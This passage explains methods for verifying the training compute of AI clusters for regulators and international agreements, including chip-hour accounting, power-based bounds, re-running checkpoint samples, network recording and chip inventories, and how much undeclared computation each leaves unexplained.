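The energy figure may not be independent either. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, expects developers to track training compute partly to derive their energy consumption from it. A meter reading from a cloud provider or electricity company would be separate evidence if the verifier received it directly.

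European law doesn't yet require the full comparison. Developers need to use only one of the two methods, though they must keep records of how they used it, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The AI Office would have to request a second estimate, and its existing powers are sufficient to do so, according to the Joint Research Centre's study.

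The study also suggests asking developers, three to four weeks before a run begins, for their planned number of chips, expected utilisation and training time. These figures would be useful later because developers would have committed to them before knowing their final totals.

A regulator could estimate training compute from a model's test results, since performance tends to improve with compute. A model that did unusually well for its reported compute would be worth investigating. But the model might be efficient, and Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models suggests that outside estimates tend to be too high.

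### Accounting for a whole cluster

A verifier that checks one declared run learns nothing about what else the cluster did. In compute accounting, the verifier starts with all the computation the hardware could have done and subtracts the uses it can confirm. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this with sensors outside the chips.

| Method | Total use | Use that the declarations explain |
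|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Hours in which the chips were active | Declared operations ÷ operations an efficient chip performs per hour |
| Operations | Estimate from power and other measurements | Declared operations × an allowance for repeated calculations |
| Power patterns | Hours in which the chips were active | Hours that match the pattern of a confirmed workload |

Suppose each of the 20,000 GPUs performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Over 90 days, the cluster performs

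20,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

The GPUs run for 43.2 million hours in total. If the declared work accounts for 41 million of them, about 5% remain, enough for 3 × 10^24 operations at that speed. According to the records, this is the upper limit on undeclared computation, since some or all of the remaining hours may have gone to failed jobs and maintenance. It is well below the European threshold of 10^25, so the verifier can conclude that the cluster did not also complete an undeclared run above that threshold in those 90 days.

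Leaving 5% of use unexplained is too much for a larger cluster. With 100,000 GPUs, the total is 3.1 × 10^26 operations, and 5% of that is 1.6 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The verifier would have to explain all but 3.2% of the cluster's use. California's threshold is ten times higher, so the verifier could leave up to 32% unexplained there.

These percentages will have to keep falling. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues and the threshold stays the same, the share of the largest site's use that a verifier can leave unexplained will halve every seven months. A 3.2% allowance would become 0.8% after 14 months. Unexplained operations also add up. At the 20,000-GPU cluster, four successive periods with 3 × 10^24 unexplained operations each would total 1.2 × 10^25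 in a year.

The chip-hour method depends heavily on how fast the verifier expects the chips to work. If the verifier assumed 4.4 × 10^14 operations per second, 10% more than this developer achieved, the declared run would account for only 37 million chip-hours. Almost 14% of the cluster's use would appear unexplained, even though the developer had hidden nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the expected speed on what similar clusters achieve in practice, and helping honest operators reach that speed.

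The operations method has a similar problem with repeated calculations. If a developer declares 6 × 10^25 required operations and recalculates everything it can to save memory, its chips execute 8 × 10^25. A quarter of the executed operations would then appear undeclared unless the check allowed for one third more than the declared number. The method is simpler for inference, which normally has no such repetition. The power readings can also be ambiguous, because the same readings might fit one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was serving customers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could then account for the chip's use by showing that it has the results of one of those workloads.

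Matching power patterns requires no assumption about speed or repeated calculations, but it needs reference recordings of every declared workload. The verifier could make these recordings by running the workloads on similar chips.

Precision also depends on the number of sensors. Using one for every data-centre AI chip would mean making and installing millions, while using one per server rack would be much easier but would leave a larger share unexplained. Baker and colleagues therefore think sensors outside the chips best suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computation.

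### What a power record cannot exclude

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how small the unexplained share could become for an A100 if the verifier relied mainly on power, allowing for an operator that tries to mislead the verifier. Their result is a bound on the number of undeclared operations that a perfect power record could not rule out, expressed as a fraction of the operations the chip could perform at peak speed in the declared number format.

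Two limits determine the bound. Any extra work must fit within the verifier's uncertainty about energy, and it must also fit in the time that the declared work leaves free:

bound = the smaller of (h × Δr + ΔP₀ ÷ F) ÷ r and (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of the chip's peak capacity that the declared work used, and F is the chip's peak speed. Δr is the uncertainty in the declared work's energy per operation, and ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in baseline power. r is the lowest energy an extra operation could use. g is 2 if the declared work is 16-bit, because an A100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones.

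For 16-bit work, the measured values were 1.09 picojoules (pJ) for Δr, 41.2 watts for ΔP₀ and 0.51 pJ for r. The bound is largest when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. The energy uncertainty is then 0.46 + 0.13 = 0.59 pJ per operation of peak capacity, and dividing that by r gives 1.16. The time limit is also 1.16 (0.58 × 2). The bound can exceed 1 because it is expressed as a multiple of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

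Extra information lowers the bound considerably. The last column applies the A100 fractions to 20,000 H100s running for 90 days, which could perform at most 1.5 × 10^26 16-bit operations. Its figures give only a sense of scale, since nobody has measured the bound for an H100 or worked it out for a cluster.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Bound | Operations for the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
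| Power and the declared number format | 1.16 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| It also re-runs the declared work under matched conditions | 0.34 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Any undeclared work also uses at least as much energy per operation as a tested language-model layer | 0.071 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| The chip also stays in use throughout, which narrows the range of baseline power | 0.059 | 9.1 × 10^24 |

The first row is a worst case that real hardware may not reach. But in tests on an A100, a power record could fail to rule out the use of at least 41% of the chip's capacity. So power alone is weak evidence against a dishonest operator, even with a perfect meter.

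The result in the second row is not achievable today. Matching the conditions requires knowing the clock speed of the operator's chips, and Kimpson and colleagues write that no method for observing it independently is ready for use. Without knowing the clock speed, re-running the work would leave the bound at about 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the energy per operation of the verifier's chips is within 0.05 pJ of that of the operator's chips. That is reasonable for chips of the same model, but a difference of 0.2 pJ would raise the bound to 0.54.

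The third row depends on an assumption about work that the verifier, by definition, hasn't seen. The assumption comes from measurements of one layer of the language model Pythia-6.9B, and other useful work might need less energy. In the fourth row, most of the remaining uncertainty is about baseline power. Measuring that power directly, through a channel the verifier trusts, would roughly halve the bound again, to 0.030.

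Even the lowest figure in the table would leave 9.1 × 10^24 operations unaccounted for at the example cluster, about three times the 5% remainder. To reach 5%, a verifier would need evidence other than power data.

### Re-running samples, network records and chip inventories

| Evidence | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples | Whether the declared work produced the declared results | Undeclared work |
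| Network records | Which work the servers did, and when | Servers without a recorder |
| Chip inventory | How many chips exist and where they are | What the chips did |

The power bound assumes that the declared work really happened, which a verifier can test by re-running samples of it. The developer saves the model's state at regular intervals during training. The verifier picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved state at the start of each, and checks that the result approximately matches the next saved state. During the re-run, the verifier can also count the required operations and measure their energy use on its own meter.

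A small random sample can be enough. If 5% of the intervals were false, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false interval. But repeating each interval can take a lot of computation. If the developer divided its 90-day run into 10,000 intervals of 13 minutes, repeating 60 of them would take 13 hours on all 20,000 GPUs, or 54 days on a trusted cluster of 200. One-minute intervals would reduce the time on the smaller cluster to about four days, though the developer would have to save the model's state much more often.

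Both sides would also have to trust the data centre where the verifier does this, because it would handle the developer's model, code and data. Scher and Thiergart call such a data centre "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that verifiers would need further tests to make sure nobody had constructed the saved states to pass the check.

Network records can cover work that the developer didn't declare. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes devices that record the data entering and leaving the servers. The operator keeps the recordings, and the verifier receives only hashes, short fingerprints that would no longer match if anyone changed the data. The verifier later selects a few hashes at random. The operator must submit the corresponding recordings to a secure room, where computers repeat the work and report only whether it followed the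 rules.

Such records could show whether a server was training or answering customers, and which model it was using. Cankaya considers this essential for an agreement between rival states, because the total number of operations used to train a model is little help in determining whether anyone used it for a forbidden purpose. The proposal is a working draft. Its target cost is less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Recording all the traffic between individual chips would be harder. Baker and colleagues point out that some of those links are built into the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware.

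Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the network as well as recording it. For example, an operator might connect a group of 128 chips with fast links but allow only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still send text to customers, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates that training across many groups requires.

Re-running samples and recording network traffic only help with hardware that the verifier knows about. To account for other hardware, a chip inventory tracks AI chips from the factory to the data centre and eventually to their destruction. Scher and Thiergart consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras, if governments let them in.

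The inventory would have to extend well beyond the best-known developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The inventory would also have to include fairly small sites. President Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The 20,000-GPU cluster would not have had to be reported, although it could pass the European training threshold in about 15 days. Even 5,000 GPUs at the same speed could perform 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

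### Combining the evidence

Power records are still useful in such a system because they can help identify the kind of work as well as set an upper limit on the amount. In their simulations of facility power, Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator might try to disguise training. Against the most effective disguise, their method caught at least 87% of runs over a day, with false alarms in 0.1% of runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise also took roughly two to four times as much compute. A verifier could therefore have some confidence that a small unexplained remainder did not contain a large synchronised run, even if the energy total could not rule one out.

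Combining methods helps more when they fail independently. Three independent checks that each missed 30% of violations would all miss only about 3%, but if they used the same logs from the operator, one false log could cause them all to miss a violation. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of verification that don't rely on the same equipment, along with protected channels for whistleblowers. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and any of them might have noticed a seriously false declaration. The chance that someone notices could fall as AI does more of the development work and fewer people are involved.

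Most of these methods aren't ready for use between rival states. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation are not verifiable today but could be after about five years of serious effort. They assume that training across many small sites will become practical and that states will want to keep even regulated AI work secret, so a domestic regulator with legal powers might need less.

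Both sides also need to agree in advance on how to handle evidence that doesn't match. Cankaya warns that an operator could dismiss every discrepancy as a malfunction, and that the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. If 5% of chip-hours were unexplained, the verifier might first ask for maintenance and failure records, then re-run samples of work from those hours, and send inspectors only if the hours still had no explanation.
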